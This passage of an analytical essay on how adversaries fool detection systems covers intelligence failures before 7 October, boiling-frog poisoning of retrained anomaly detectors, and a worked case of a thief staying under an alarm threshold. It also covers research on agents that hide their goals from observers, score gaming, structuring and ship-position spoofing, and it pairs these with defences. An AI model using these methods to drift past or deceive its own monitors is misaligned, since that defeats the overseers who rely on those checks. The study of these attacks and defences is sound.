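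The sentries who watched the border through cameras saw the preparations grow. People in civilian clothes came to the fence with maps once or twice a week, then every day, then almost constantly. Officers told one sentry that these people were farmers and threatened another sentry with a court martial if she kept talking about it. Nearly all the sentries were young women, and several survivors believe officers ignored the sentries for that reason. Jones and Pinfold think this may have played a part but warn against giving it too much weight, since officers also dismissed the captured plan.

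Israel had set up a "devil's advocate" unit to argue against the prevailing view after the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973, when intelligence officers had explained away similar evidence. By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Its head warned in writing on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He repeated the warning in a speech on the 26th and presented it to the chief of military intelligence on the 27th, but it had no effect. The unit's isolation had helped it to think independently but also made it easy to ignore. Hanauer and Connell doubt that more staff would have helped, because the leaders were unwilling to be persuaded.

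The timing also counts against the technological explanation. Working sensors would have given the army a few minutes' notice. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond said that an hour would have been enough to position his troops, and the sentries and analysts had given weeks or months of notice. Reliance on technology left the border with few other defences once the sensors were gone, but it does not explain why officers rejected warnings they already had. Jones and Pinfold also put most of the blame on assumptions from the political leadership. The two causes probably reinforced each other, since officers who trusted the fence had less reason to take the sentries' warnings seriously.

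Very little is known about what role, if any, AI played in the failure to anticipate the 7 October attack. Jones and Pinfold count AI tools associated with Unit 8200 among the capabilities that made Israel overconfident. But in the dismissals described by Hanauer and Connell and in reports of the army inquiry, officers made the decisions, not software. It is not publicly known whether any program sorted or ranked the reports before analysts saw them. The attack is therefore good evidence of how an adversary can exploit a baseline, which in this case existed in people's heads and files, but it would be wrong to cite it as a case of a deceived AI system.

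### The boiling frog

Software that keeps updating its own baseline has a similar weakness. One example is an anomaly detector that operators regularly retrain on recent data. It raises an alarm when new data departs from the baseline.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this on traffic from Abilene, the backbone of an American research network with 12 sites. The data recorded the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 measurements per link each week. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique, to find the four main patterns, and raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic did not fit them.

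The attacker in the test controls one of the network's entry points and wants to overwhelm a victim with a flood of traffic. In the week before the flood, the attacker adds junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route, which makes traffic there more variable. When the detector retrains, its patterns shift to fit this variation, so the flood then matches them much better.

On clean data the detector missed 4% of attacks. Chaff that added an average of 4% to the traffic on the route doubled the miss rate, and chaff that added 10% raised it to 24%. Adding chaff gradually was more effective still. When the attacker raised the traffic volume by 5% a week for three weeks, the attack had a 50% chance of getting through. The researchers named this the boiling frog strategy, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pot if the water heats slowly enough.

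The group explained the mechanism in a longer paper, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). The detector retrained every week on the previous week's data, after discarding anything it had flagged. It might flag a large dose of chaff, but a small dose gets into the training data and widens the range of traffic it treats as normal, so a somewhat larger dose gets in the following week. The attacker needs little knowledge to do this. One method adds chaff at random times, while a better one adds the most when the attacker's own link is already busy.

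These results come from one network and one type of detector, and the researchers added the chaff to recorded traffic. Other detectors can have the same weakness, however. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar attack on anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which computers use to estimate the delays between them.

### Doubling in 70 days below the alarm

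Suppose a company counts the files that a department downloads each day, and an alarm sounds when the count exceeds the average of the previous 30 days by more than three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far daily counts typically stray from the average. The department normally downloads 1,000 files a day, with a standard deviation of 50 files (5%), so the alarm sounds above 1,150. A thief in the department then raises the total by 1% a day.

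After 70 days the department is downloading about 2,007 files a day, twice the original number. The thief's downloads have also raised the average of the previous 30 days to about 1,726. The standard deviation has grown to about 174 files, roughly twice what ordinary variation alone would produce, because daily counts rose so much over those 30 days. The alarm threshold is therefore about 2,249, well above the day's expected count.

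The expected count stays below the alarm threshold on all 70 days. Random variation would probably set off the alarm once or twice, most likely in the second or third week. But the count would usually drop back below the threshold the next day, and the staff would then have a precedent for ignoring the next alarm.

The growing standard deviation helps the thief a great deal. If the company held it at 5% of the average, the thief's expected count would cross the alarm threshold on day 23. But this is a weak defence, because a thief who increased downloads by only 0.9% a day would stay below the threshold and still double them in 78 days.

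### Hiding a goal from an observer

Some observers try to work out what an adversary wants, rather than just judging individual events. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that knows it is being observed in this way. The agent earns rewards for its actions, and its goals are the situations that earn the most. The observer uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. The agent can't hide its actions, so it chooses ones that lead the observer to infer the wrong goal.

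Diversionary deception leads the observer to a false conclusion, no matter which, while targeted deception leads to a particular one. Equivocal deception makes a real goal and a false one look equally likely. To produce each kind, the agent maximises its ordinary reward plus an extra term, weighted by β, that rewards deception. In the table, x is how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and x* and x_false are the corresponding frequencies for its best honest plan and for a plan that points to the false goal. G and D are the time it spends at its real and decoy goals.

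The experiment had five agents on a computer network, some real and some decoys, and an attacker who tried to pick out a real one. Each kind of deception had two set-ups, with 100 runs of each. The table shows the choices of an attacker who used a neural network for inference.

| Deception | Extra term | Runs in which the attacker chose a real agent | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99 to 100 of 100 | 100% |
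| Diversionary (β = 0.4) | + β Σ(x − x*)² | 0 of 100 | 98.0% to 99.1% |
| Targeted (β = 0.02) | − β Σ(x − x_false)² | 0 of 100 | 99.9% or more |
| Equivocal (β = 50) | − β (G − D)² | 34 to 36 of 100 | 99.98% or more |

In this experiment the deceiver was defending a network, but an attacker could use the same mathematics. The deception reduced the reward by less than 2% in every case. The loss was small partly because the experiment gave the decoys only 1% of the real agents' rewards, so the decoys could behave oddly and lose almost nothing. More deception was not always better. In one diversionary set-up with a single real agent, raising β to 0.9 let the attacker find that agent in 42 runs out of 100.

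Kim and colleagues also prove upper limits on the loss, each proportional to β. For equivocal deception the limit is β(G* − D*)²/R*, where R* is the reward from the best honest plan, and G* and D* are the times spent at the real and decoy goals under that plan. If the two times are equal, the limit is zero and the deception loses no reward. A deceiver should therefore pick a false goal that its real plan already serves. Hamas was in a similar position, because governing Gaza, bringing in money and drilling its fighters would have suited either a movement that wanted calm or one that was preparing for war.

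The observers in the experiment took the behaviour at face value, and Kim and colleagues leave observers who expect deception to future work. Their figures therefore show what an agent gives up to deceive a naive observer. Even in their model, the agent has to reach its real goals a minimum number of times, so an observer who suspects deception can concentrate on the actions that the agent cannot avoid.

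### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence against a drifting baseline is to fix it at a date when the operators trust the data. Operators can also add an alarm for slow trends, for instance by comparing the average of the last 30 days with that of the 30 days before. Averages vary much less than single days. If the days vary independently, the gap between two 30-day averages has a standard deviation of about 1.3%, so the company can set its trend alarm at three times that, or 3.9%. The table compares these alarms in the downloaded-files example, ignoring random variation.

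| Alarm | When a thief who adds 1% a day crosses it | How soon a careful thief can double the downloads | Honest activity that sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day average plus three standard deviations | Never | 70 days or less | Sudden surges |
| The same, with the standard deviation held at 5% | Day 23 | 78 days or slightly less | Sudden surges, rapid lasting growth |
| Fixed at 1,150 files | Day 15 | Never | Any lasting growth |
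| 30-day average more than 3.9% above the previous one | Day 15 | About 18 months | Seasonal peaks, new projects |

The fixed baseline is the strongest of these, but legitimate change soon causes false alarms. If the department's legitimate work grew by 10% a year, the alarm would sound on nearly one day in five by the end of the first year. Operators would then want to reset the baseline, and a patient thief could wait for them to do so. Somebody therefore has to find a reason for the growth outside the data, such as new staff, before accepting the new level. It can also be hard to choose a baseline date that precedes the hostile activity. Hamas began planning its attack as early as 2017, so a baseline for Gaza from 2020 would have included several years of preparation.

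The trend alarm does not stop the thief, but it makes the theft take a year and a half instead of 70 days, which leaves more time for an audit or an accident to reveal it. A trend alarm would also have suited the sentries' reports. Hanauer and Connell point out that each day's report might not have seemed alarming on its own, but the change over months indicated that Hamas's intentions might be shifting. However, a trend alarm produces a burst of false alarms at every seasonal peak unless the operators compare each month with the same month a year earlier, which requires a year of clean data.

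A defender can also make the baseline less sensitive to extreme values. *Antidote* replaced the detector's measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Poisoning then had little effect, and the new detector did about as well as the old one on clean data. Limiting how much of the data one party can supply also helps. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* gives mathematical bounds for a detector that keeps updating an average. An unconstrained attacker can poison this detector effectively, but outside constraints, such as a limit on the attacker's share of the traffic, can make the attack arbitrarily difficult. A company could similarly cap how far any one employee can move the department's baseline, though the cap would be less effective against a thief with several accounts.

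Defenders also benefit from watching for signs that are hard to hide. A few leaders can plan an invasion without phones, but thousands of fighters have to be told before they can attack, and telling them leaves traces. In Gaza those traces appeared among the lower ranks, whom Unit 8200 had chosen not to follow. Similarly, a thief can disguise individual payments but must eventually move the money somewhere they can use it. Such signs tend to appear late and in large volumes of dull data, so a defender must monitor for years to gain perhaps a few hours of warning.

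Organisations should treat a channel's silence as information. An alarm needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, so that someone investigates a Friday without riots after a summer of them. Equipment can send a regular signal to show that it is working, with an alarm at a separate site if the signals stop. With 100 sensors that each fail once a year, somebody would have to investigate a silence about twice a week. But if the faults were independent, three sensors would fail within the same clock hour less than once in 400 years. Storms and power cuts do knock out several at once, so most alarms for simultaneous failures would have innocent causes. They should still be rare enough for someone to check each one, though.

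None of this helps if the defender is afraid to react. Israeli officials reasonably worried about exposing their sources, and an adversary who watches the defender can exploit that worry. One remedy is to raise readiness on randomly chosen nights, so that a real alert looks like another drill. This conditions the adversary to treat alerts as routine, but it tires the defender's troops, and they too may stop taking alerts seriously.

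## People who shape their records to pass a score

Lenders, insurers, tax offices and benefit agencies judge people largely by records those people supply, such as application forms, bank statements and tax returns. People can shape these records without committing a crime. Someone who opens another credit card because a website recommended it is trying to influence a decision system, as is someone who invents a salary, but only the second person is lying. Defenders have to deal with both, and measures aimed at fraudsters often hurt honest applicants too.

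### Moving a score past the pass mark

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could choose pupils by the number of books in their homes. Parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books, which would raise the number without making the child a better student.

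Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two moves. The institution publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) an applicant with features x. The applicant can then change x to x' at a cost c(x, x'), and picks the x' that maximises f(x') − c(x, x'). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so applicants only make changes that cost less than 2. The institution wants to judge the original x, so it has to allow for the applicant's response when it chooses f.

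Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those with a true score of 60 or more are good risks. The pass mark is 60, a loan is worth $100 to the applicant, and each extra point costs $5 in fees and effort. An applicant can afford up to 20 extra points, so everyone with a true score of 40 or more can pass, although someone at exactly 40 only breaks even. If the lender raises the mark to 80, nobody with a true score below 60 can profitably reach it. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants spread evenly over the scale.

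| Pass mark and behaviour | Bad risks accepted | Good risks rejected | Total spent by good risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, nobody games | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 60, everyone games who can gain by it | 200 | 0 | $0 |
| 70, everyone games who can gain by it | 100 | 0 | $2,500 |
| 80, everyone games who can gain by it | 0 | 0 | $10,000 |
| 80, good risks refuse to game | 0 | 200 | $0 |

The higher mark restores the lender's accuracy only if good applicants game the score as well. Those who score between 60 and 80 must spend up to $100 on gaming it or lose loans they would have repaid. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must pay to pass. It proves, for a broad class of cost functions, that an institution cannot raise its accuracy against gaming in this way without raising the social burden.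 The paper suggests considering marks between the two extremes, such as the 70 in the table.

The burden is also uneven. A good applicant who has to pay $10 a point, perhaps because they have little spare time or money, can add only 10 points, so a mark of 80 shuts out all such applicants with true scores between 60 and 70. A fraud ring that buys false documents in bulk might pay $2 a point, so its members could add up to 50 points and reach 80 from a true score of 30. The lender would need a mark of 110 to keep them all out, but the scale stops at 100, so raising the mark is a poor defence against professionals.

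### Giving weight to what is costly to change

A lender can instead rely less on features that applicants can easily change. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where some lenders set credit limits based on how people use their phones. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use, and paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls. The responses showed that outgoing calls and messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. The researchers then built a model in which they weighted each habit partly by how hard it was to change.

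Self-reported facts are even easier to change. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. A benefit agency that uses such a question gets less accurate data because people know why it is asking.

Some changes people make to raise a score are worth encouraging. An applicant who pays off a debt to improve a credit score becomes a better risk, while one who opens unnecessary accounts does not. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models decision rules that produce both responses, because an action that changes someone's features can also improve the outcome the institution cares about. A designer should try to make real improvement the easiest way to pass.

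### Splitting payments to stay under a threshold

Some checks use a fixed threshold instead of a score. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Financial institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Someone who wants to avoid a report might deposit $9,900 on each of several days. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* calls this structuring, which means breaking up transactions to evade the reporting rules.

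Splitting the cash within one day does not work, because banks add up a customer's cash transactions for the whole business day, even across branches and accounts. Splitting it over several days keeps each daily total under the $10,000 limit, but the absence of larger deposits is then as much a sign of splitting as the many deposits just under the limit. Suppose a restaurant's weekly cash deposits average $9,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000. If they follow a bell curve, about 31% of them should exceed $10,000, and the chance that 20 in a row all stay below it is about one in 1,600.

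A bank doesn't have to prove a crime before reporting such a pattern. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, restates the rule that banks must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade reporting.

*How strong are international standards in practice?* (Nershi, 2025) examined trades of Bitcoin and Ethereum for ordinary currencies on cryptocurrency exchanges in July, August and early September 2020. Some countries required exchanges to check a customer's identity only for trades of at least 1,000 dollars or euros, or 100,000 yen in Japan. Nershi used the number of trades at nearby sizes to estimate how many to expect just below the limit, and found a significant surplus in five of the six combinations of cryptocurrency and currency. There was no such surplus on exchanges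 that checked every customer or on unregulated exchanges.

Nershi describes the surplus as two to eight times the expected number of trades. That looks too high, because the paper's formula divides the surplus from a 100-dollar range by the trades expected in a single ten-dollar band. Compared with the trades expected across the whole range, the surplus is roughly 20% to 80%, which is still a clear sign of avoidance.

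The British Virgin Islands introduced a $1,000 limit on 10 July 2020, during the study. Nershi looked at trades within a $500 window around the limit, so each $10 band covers 2% of the window. The share of Bitcoin trades in the band just below the limit rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with unregulated exchanges, and the share of Ethereum trades rose by 3.4 points. Nershi treats this as supporting evidence because only a few days of data came from before the change. The method also cannot distinguish money launderers from customers who dislike showing identification.

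Launderers can switch to methods that leave less of a pattern. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) found that US reports of structuring, or splitting deposits, rose when many cash businesses closed in the spring of 2020. This suggests that criminals had been mixing their cash with the businesses' takings, and began splitting deposits when they no longer could. A count of split deposits therefore misses much of the laundering.

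A pattern is also useless unless somebody acts on it. *Offender structures $2.5 million over five years to evade tax*, from the Australian financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC, describes a man who split more than A$2.5 million into small cash deposits. The investigation began with a bank's report that he had brought in over A$1 million in cash and a cheque for A$570,000 in one visit. A court fined him A$7,000 and ordered him to pay a penalty of over A$1 million.

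### How successful concealment becomes a record of innocence

A system that learns from past cases can mistake uncaught fraud for honesty, like the customs office that files unopened containers as clean. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the selective labels problem, in which the data available for judging a new system come from decisions made under the old one. In fraud work, a label records whether a case was fraudulent, and it is reliable only if someone investigated.

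Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Half of the frauds follow an old pattern that the insurer's fraud model scores highly. The other half come from a new scheme in which garages bill for repairs they never made, and the model gives these low scores. The insurer investigates the 300 highest-scoring claims, finds the 100 old-style frauds, and records the other 9,900 claims as honest. According to these records, the model caught every fraud. The insurer then trains its next model on them, and that model learns to treat bills for repairs that were never made as honest.

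Statisticians can correct for missed frauds if they know enough about how investigators miss them. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats a case without a confirmed fraud as unknown rather than innocent. If investigators miss a share η of frauds, the recorded fraud rate is (1 − η) times the true rate. In the example, η is one half, so the insurer records a fraud rate of 1% instead of 2%. But the paper assumes that every fraud is equally likely to escape. An adversary tries to make that assumption false, and in the example the insurer catches all the old frauds but misses all the new ones.

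The data also includes honest cases wrongly labelled as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that once a system has blocked a case as fraud, nobody may ever find out whether it was honest. The next model trained on this data may block similar honest customers.

The remedy is to investigate some claims that look innocent. If the insurer picked 300 of the 9,700 unexamined claims at random, it would have about a 96% chance of including at least one false garage bill and would find three on average, but it would double the number of investigations. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, propose a compromise: drawing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. In their simulations, a model trained on claims chosen this way learned the true pattern, while one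 trained only on the highest-scoring claims could fail to learn it, even with more data.

Random cases should supplement targeted ones, not replace them. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) simulated ways of choosing US tax returns for audit. Models trained only on random audits brought in $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than models that also learned from targeted audits. Audit results also go out of date as adversaries change their methods. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) therefore examines how much evidence a company needs, and how recent it must be, before letting software take each kind of action alone.

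### How many audits make cheating unprofitable

Audits can also deter cheats, because an auditor can compare a record with the facts behind it. The collapse of Tricolor, an American company that sold cars on credit to people with poor credit histories, shows why a cheat might fear an audit. Tricolor borrowed from banks against its customers' loans, and the banks accepted only loans that met certain criteria. According to the law firm Cadwalader, prosecutors allege that staff manually edited the fields for overdue payments and last payment dates so that bad loans appeared to qualify.

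In *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025), the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan alleges that by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion, partly because it had pledged the same loans to several lenders. When lenders began asking questions, the founder, Daniel Chu, discussed possible excuses on a secretly recorded call. He worried that an auditor might ask the company to "pull this up on your screen", which he said "would be a problem". Tricolor filed for bankruptcy in September 2025, owing its largest lenders more than $900 million.

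Two finance executives pleaded guilty in December 2025, and the former chief operating officer has since pleaded guilty too, according to Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*. Chu pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tricolor Founder, Ex-COO Plead Not Guilty to Fraud Charges* (2026).

An organisation can work out how many random audits it needs to deter a cheat. Let g be the gain from cheating undetected, L the loss if caught, and p the chance of an audit. If audits always find cheating, a cheat's expected profit is:

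(1 − p)g − pL

Cheating stops paying when this is zero or less, which happens when:

p ≥ g ÷ (g + L)

If a cheat gains $1,000 when missed and loses $9,000 when caught, the organisation has to audit 10% of cases. If audits detect only half the cheats they examine, the chance of being caught is half the audit rate, so the rate has to be 20%.

Actual audit rates can be far lower. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the share of individual US tax returns audited fell from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016, after budget cuts. At 0.5%, even perfect audits would deter a purely calculating cheat only if the loss from being caught were 199 times the gain from getting away with it. Most taxpayers must therefore have other reasons to be honest. The tax office also targets its audits, so a crude cheat is more likely than average to be audited, and someone whose return looks ordinary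 is less likely.

In the formula, the penalty must be one that the organisation can collect. If a fraudster works through a shell company and would lose only $1,000, the required rate rises to 50%. If the fraudster would lose nothing, the organisation has to check every case before paying.

An audit scheme may also investigate enough claims to learn about fraud but too few to deter it. Suppose an insurer follows the method of Revelas and colleagues, investigates 3% of claims, and predicts an average fraud rate of 2%. A claim with a predicted risk of 0.5% then has only a 0.75% chance of investigation. The insurer will eventually learn about frauds with such low predicted risk, but will hardly discourage them.

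### What audits cost, and who bears the cost

Auditing 10% of 10,000 claims at $200 per audit would cost $200,000, as much as 200 cheats would take at $1,000 each. If the audits deterred all 200, the auditors would find no fraud, and a manager might conclude that the audits were a waste of money. The insurer should therefore judge random audits by how the amount of fraud changes when the audit rate changes, not by how much money each audit recovers.

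A larger penalty would allow fewer audits. If a cheat stood to lose $99,000, an audit rate of 1% would be enough, and the cost would fall to $20,000. But if auditors wrongly found against one in every hundred honest people they audited, the 10% scheme would cost about ten innocent people $9,000 each, while the 1% scheme would cost one innocent person $99,000. The total losses are similar, but few people could afford to lose $99,000, so the cheaper scheme needs a much better appeals process.

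Random selection at least gives everyone the same chance of an audit, whereas targeted selection can depend on how much each audit costs. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* notes that the US tax agency conducts many audits cheaply by post, including most of those involving the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. More complicated returns may need interviews or visits, and the budget cuts fell hardest on examiners with specialised expertise. A tax office short of money therefore has a reason to audit poorer people, even if richer people hide more income.

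### Whether to keep the scoring rule secret

Many institutions hide their scoring rules to prevent gaming, and some evidence suggests this helps. In the Kenyan experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, then around $10, if the app classified them as a particular type of person, such as a high earner. When Björkegren and colleagues revealed the rules, ordinary models lost about 23% of their predictive performance on average, while the model that allowed for how hard each habit is to change lost about 8%. The researchers also cite a Colombian welfare programme in which local officials learned the eligibility rule. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

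Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping rules secret is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project in Germany that collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit score. The law may also limit secrecy. EU data protection rules, for example, entitle people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

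Secrecy can hurt the institution as well, since it no longer knows how applicants will respond. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the extra error an institution makes when applicants have to guess the rule. Suppose the lender in the earlier example sets its mark at 80, expecting good applicants to raise their scores to meet it, but keeps the mark secret. If applicants believe it is 75, those between 60 and 75 will stop at 75, and those between 75 and 80 will do nothing. The lender will reject all 200 of them, which is half of its good risks.

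Secrecy can also help, making the price of opacity negative. In experiments on loan data, however, Ghalme and colleagues found that the price could be large, and that secrecy could do most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had less information to help them guess the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) similarly finds that hiding the rule raises the mathematical limit on the institution's mistakes when applicants infer the current rule from past ones.

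Much of the disagreement about openness is over who the applicants are. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) compares settings in which the institution makes some of its choices at random. Revealing those choices can help the institution when applicants merely want to pass, because their interests partly match its own, but hiding them works better against an opponent who wants the institution to fail. A lender deals with both kinds and usually cannot tell them apart in advance.

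The lender can still publish what honest applicants need to know, such as which debts count against them, and keep its fraud checks secret. Random audits suit this arrangement because they do not depend on a secret formula. The lender should announce the audit rate, since it deters only people who know about it, but should not reveal which cases it will audit until applicants have submitted their records.

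## Decoys, forged positions and altered appearances

An adversary can deceive a sensor by falsifying the signal it receives or by changing how an object looks to it. Sensor data can still seem safer than forms and tax returns, because an instrument measures the world directly, while the people who fill in forms often have an interest in the decision. Shipping provides some of the best public evidence, because ships announce their positions by radio and satellites photograph the same stretches of sea.

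### How ships report their positions

International rules require ships over 300 gross tons and all passenger ships to carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which regularly broadcasts the ship's identity, position, speed and course. Nearby ships use the broadcasts to avoid collisions. Receivers on shore and on satellites also collect them, and tracking companies turn them into maps for insurers, oil traders and sanctions officials.

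AIS has no authentication, so a receiver cannot verify who sent a message or whether its contents are true. The position in a message normally comes from the ship's GPS or similar satellite navigation receiver. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, so the navigation receiver can no longer compute a position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger counterfeits, so the receiver computes a false position while seeming to work normally. The ship's AIS transponder then broadcasts the false position.

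In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) calculate that a spoofing transmitter 10 to 100 metres above the ground can reach ships 26 to 64 kilometres away, and that one on an aircraft can reach further. Spoofing affects every ship within range, including unintended targets. Off Israel, dozens of ships have appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan, probably because of air defences aimed at drones.

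Crews can also be victims of forged positions. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after its reported track jumped onto a false straight line, and the ship did not move for more than five weeks.

Interference with ships' navigation is now a daily problem in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran all but closed the strait by threatening to sink merchant ships. By November, jamming was affecting up to 1,000 ships a day, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026).

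### Testing whether a track is physically possible

A cargo ship cannot cross land or travel at 100 knots, so software can reject many false positions without checking another source. Raymaker and colleagues applied this idea to AIS records from more than 367,000 vessels, covering late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its recent movement. It flagged a report that was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, on land, or only reachable at more than 60 knots. It recorded an episode when at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour failed these tests. The software then looked for places where several ships had episodes together, because outside interference affects many ships, while a transponder that is faulty or deliberately sending false data affects only one.

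The researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, clustered in 31 areas. Thirteen of these areas match outside evidence of spoofing. In one of them, months before the *MSC Antonia* ran aground, other ships' reported positions had jumped onto a line at the same latitude to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. Another was the Strait of Hormuz, where episodes occurred more than a year before the war. An organisation that uses AIS could keep a map of such areas and give less weight to positions reported from them.

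The method misses errors of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than half an hour and interference with a single ship. It would also miss much larger errors that build up slowly, as in the boiling frog strategy. If a spoofer made a ship's reported position drift away from the true one at two knots, the position would be 89 kilometres wrong after 24 hours. The reported speed would still look ordinary, and each report would lie close to the software's prediction, which is based on earlier reports. The crew might notice by comparing the track with the ship's own speed log or a radar echo from the coast, but a distant observer has neither.

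Plausibility tests also raise false alarms. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which at least two ships jumped from the same area to almost exactly the same spot. They found many near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg and the Russian Black Sea coast, where several ships often seemed to sail round the same smooth circle. But the software also flagged ships around Amsterdam in a pattern that recurred daily and probably came from bad data. Winkel and colleagues conclude that AIS alone cannot prove spoofing. A gap in a ship's track is also ambiguous, since the ship may have been out of range of a receiving station.

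On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump due north, south, east or west, some by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues classify this as newly discovered spoofing, but Winkel and colleagues discard jumps in exactly those directions because a transmission error in one coordinate can produce them. The event also appears in a separate US government dataset, so a fault at one data supplier is unlikely, but no outside report confirms that anyone was spoofing. Nine of the 31 areas have a distinctive pattern but no such confirmation, and another nine have only weaker patterns.

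### Signing the satellite signal

A receiver can reject counterfeit signals if the real ones carry proof of their origin. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered this since July 2025 through a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each satellite sends its orbit and clock data with a short code, computed from the data and a secret key, and reveals the key a little later. The receiver recomputes the code and checks that the key belongs to a series that Galileo's operators have signed. Forgers don't know the key until it is released, and after that receivers reject new data that depends on it. The receiver therefore needs a roughly correct clock of its own, or an adversary could pass off an old key as a current one.

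OSNMA authenticates the data a satellite sends but not the signal's arrival time, which receivers use to calculate their position. An adversary who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a slight delay can therefore still change the computed position. OSNMA also does not protect receivers that use ordinary civilian GPS signals, which are unsigned. Adversaries can also corrupt a ship-tracking map in several ways that do not involve the satellites.

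| Method | What goes wrong | Ships affected | Would signed satellite signals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The receiver loses its position | All in the area | No |
| Satellite navigation spoofing | The receiver computes a false position | All in the area | Yes, except against delayed copies of real signals |
| False AIS reports | The operator broadcasts a position that the receiver did not compute | One | No |
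| Invented ship | Someone sends reports for a ship that does not exist | None | No |
| Switching off AIS | Observers receive no position | One | No |

### Looking for the ship itself

The operator of a tanker carrying sanctioned oil may prefer to broadcast a false position rather than switch off the transponder, because insurers and ports, which the tanker needs, treat silence as a warning sign. People in the port can see the ship, so the false reports are meant for distant observers. Raymaker and colleagues found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that probably did this, depending on how strict a test they used.

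Analysts can check the positions that ships broadcast against satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud. On 6 July 2025 the tanker *Skipper* was broadcasting a position in the Persian Gulf. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) compared this with a radar image from the European satellite Sentinel-1, which showed no ship there, although the *Skipper* is 333 metres long. Two days later the tanker was at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal, according to TankerTrackers, a firm that identifies tankers in satellite images. For more than a month that autumn, the *Skipper* broadcast a position off Guyana, but an image from 18 November showed it at an oil terminal in Venezuela. The US Coast Guard boarded it on 10 December.

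SkyTruth, an environmental group, published its analysis after the boarding, so the case shows that the check works but not that anyone was running it routinely. When an image shows no ship at the reported position, investigators still have to find the real one, which is easier if they already suspect a particular terminal. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) describes another case, in which a tanker reported a position off southern China while satellite images showed that it had never left its original location.

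Timing limits the check too. If a radar satellite passes over a terminal every six days, and a ship falsifies its position for only two days while it loads, the satellite has a one in three chance of passing during those two days. Defenders can also lose access to images when they need them most. WIRED's *Spoofed Tankers Are Flooding the Strait of Hormuz* reports that US satellite companies announced limits on high-resolution imagery of the region around Hormuz in April 2026, and that TankerTrackers went back to older sources and bought information from other Western suppliers. A defender who relies on commercial imagery should find out in advance who could cut it off.

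### The tanker that did not exist

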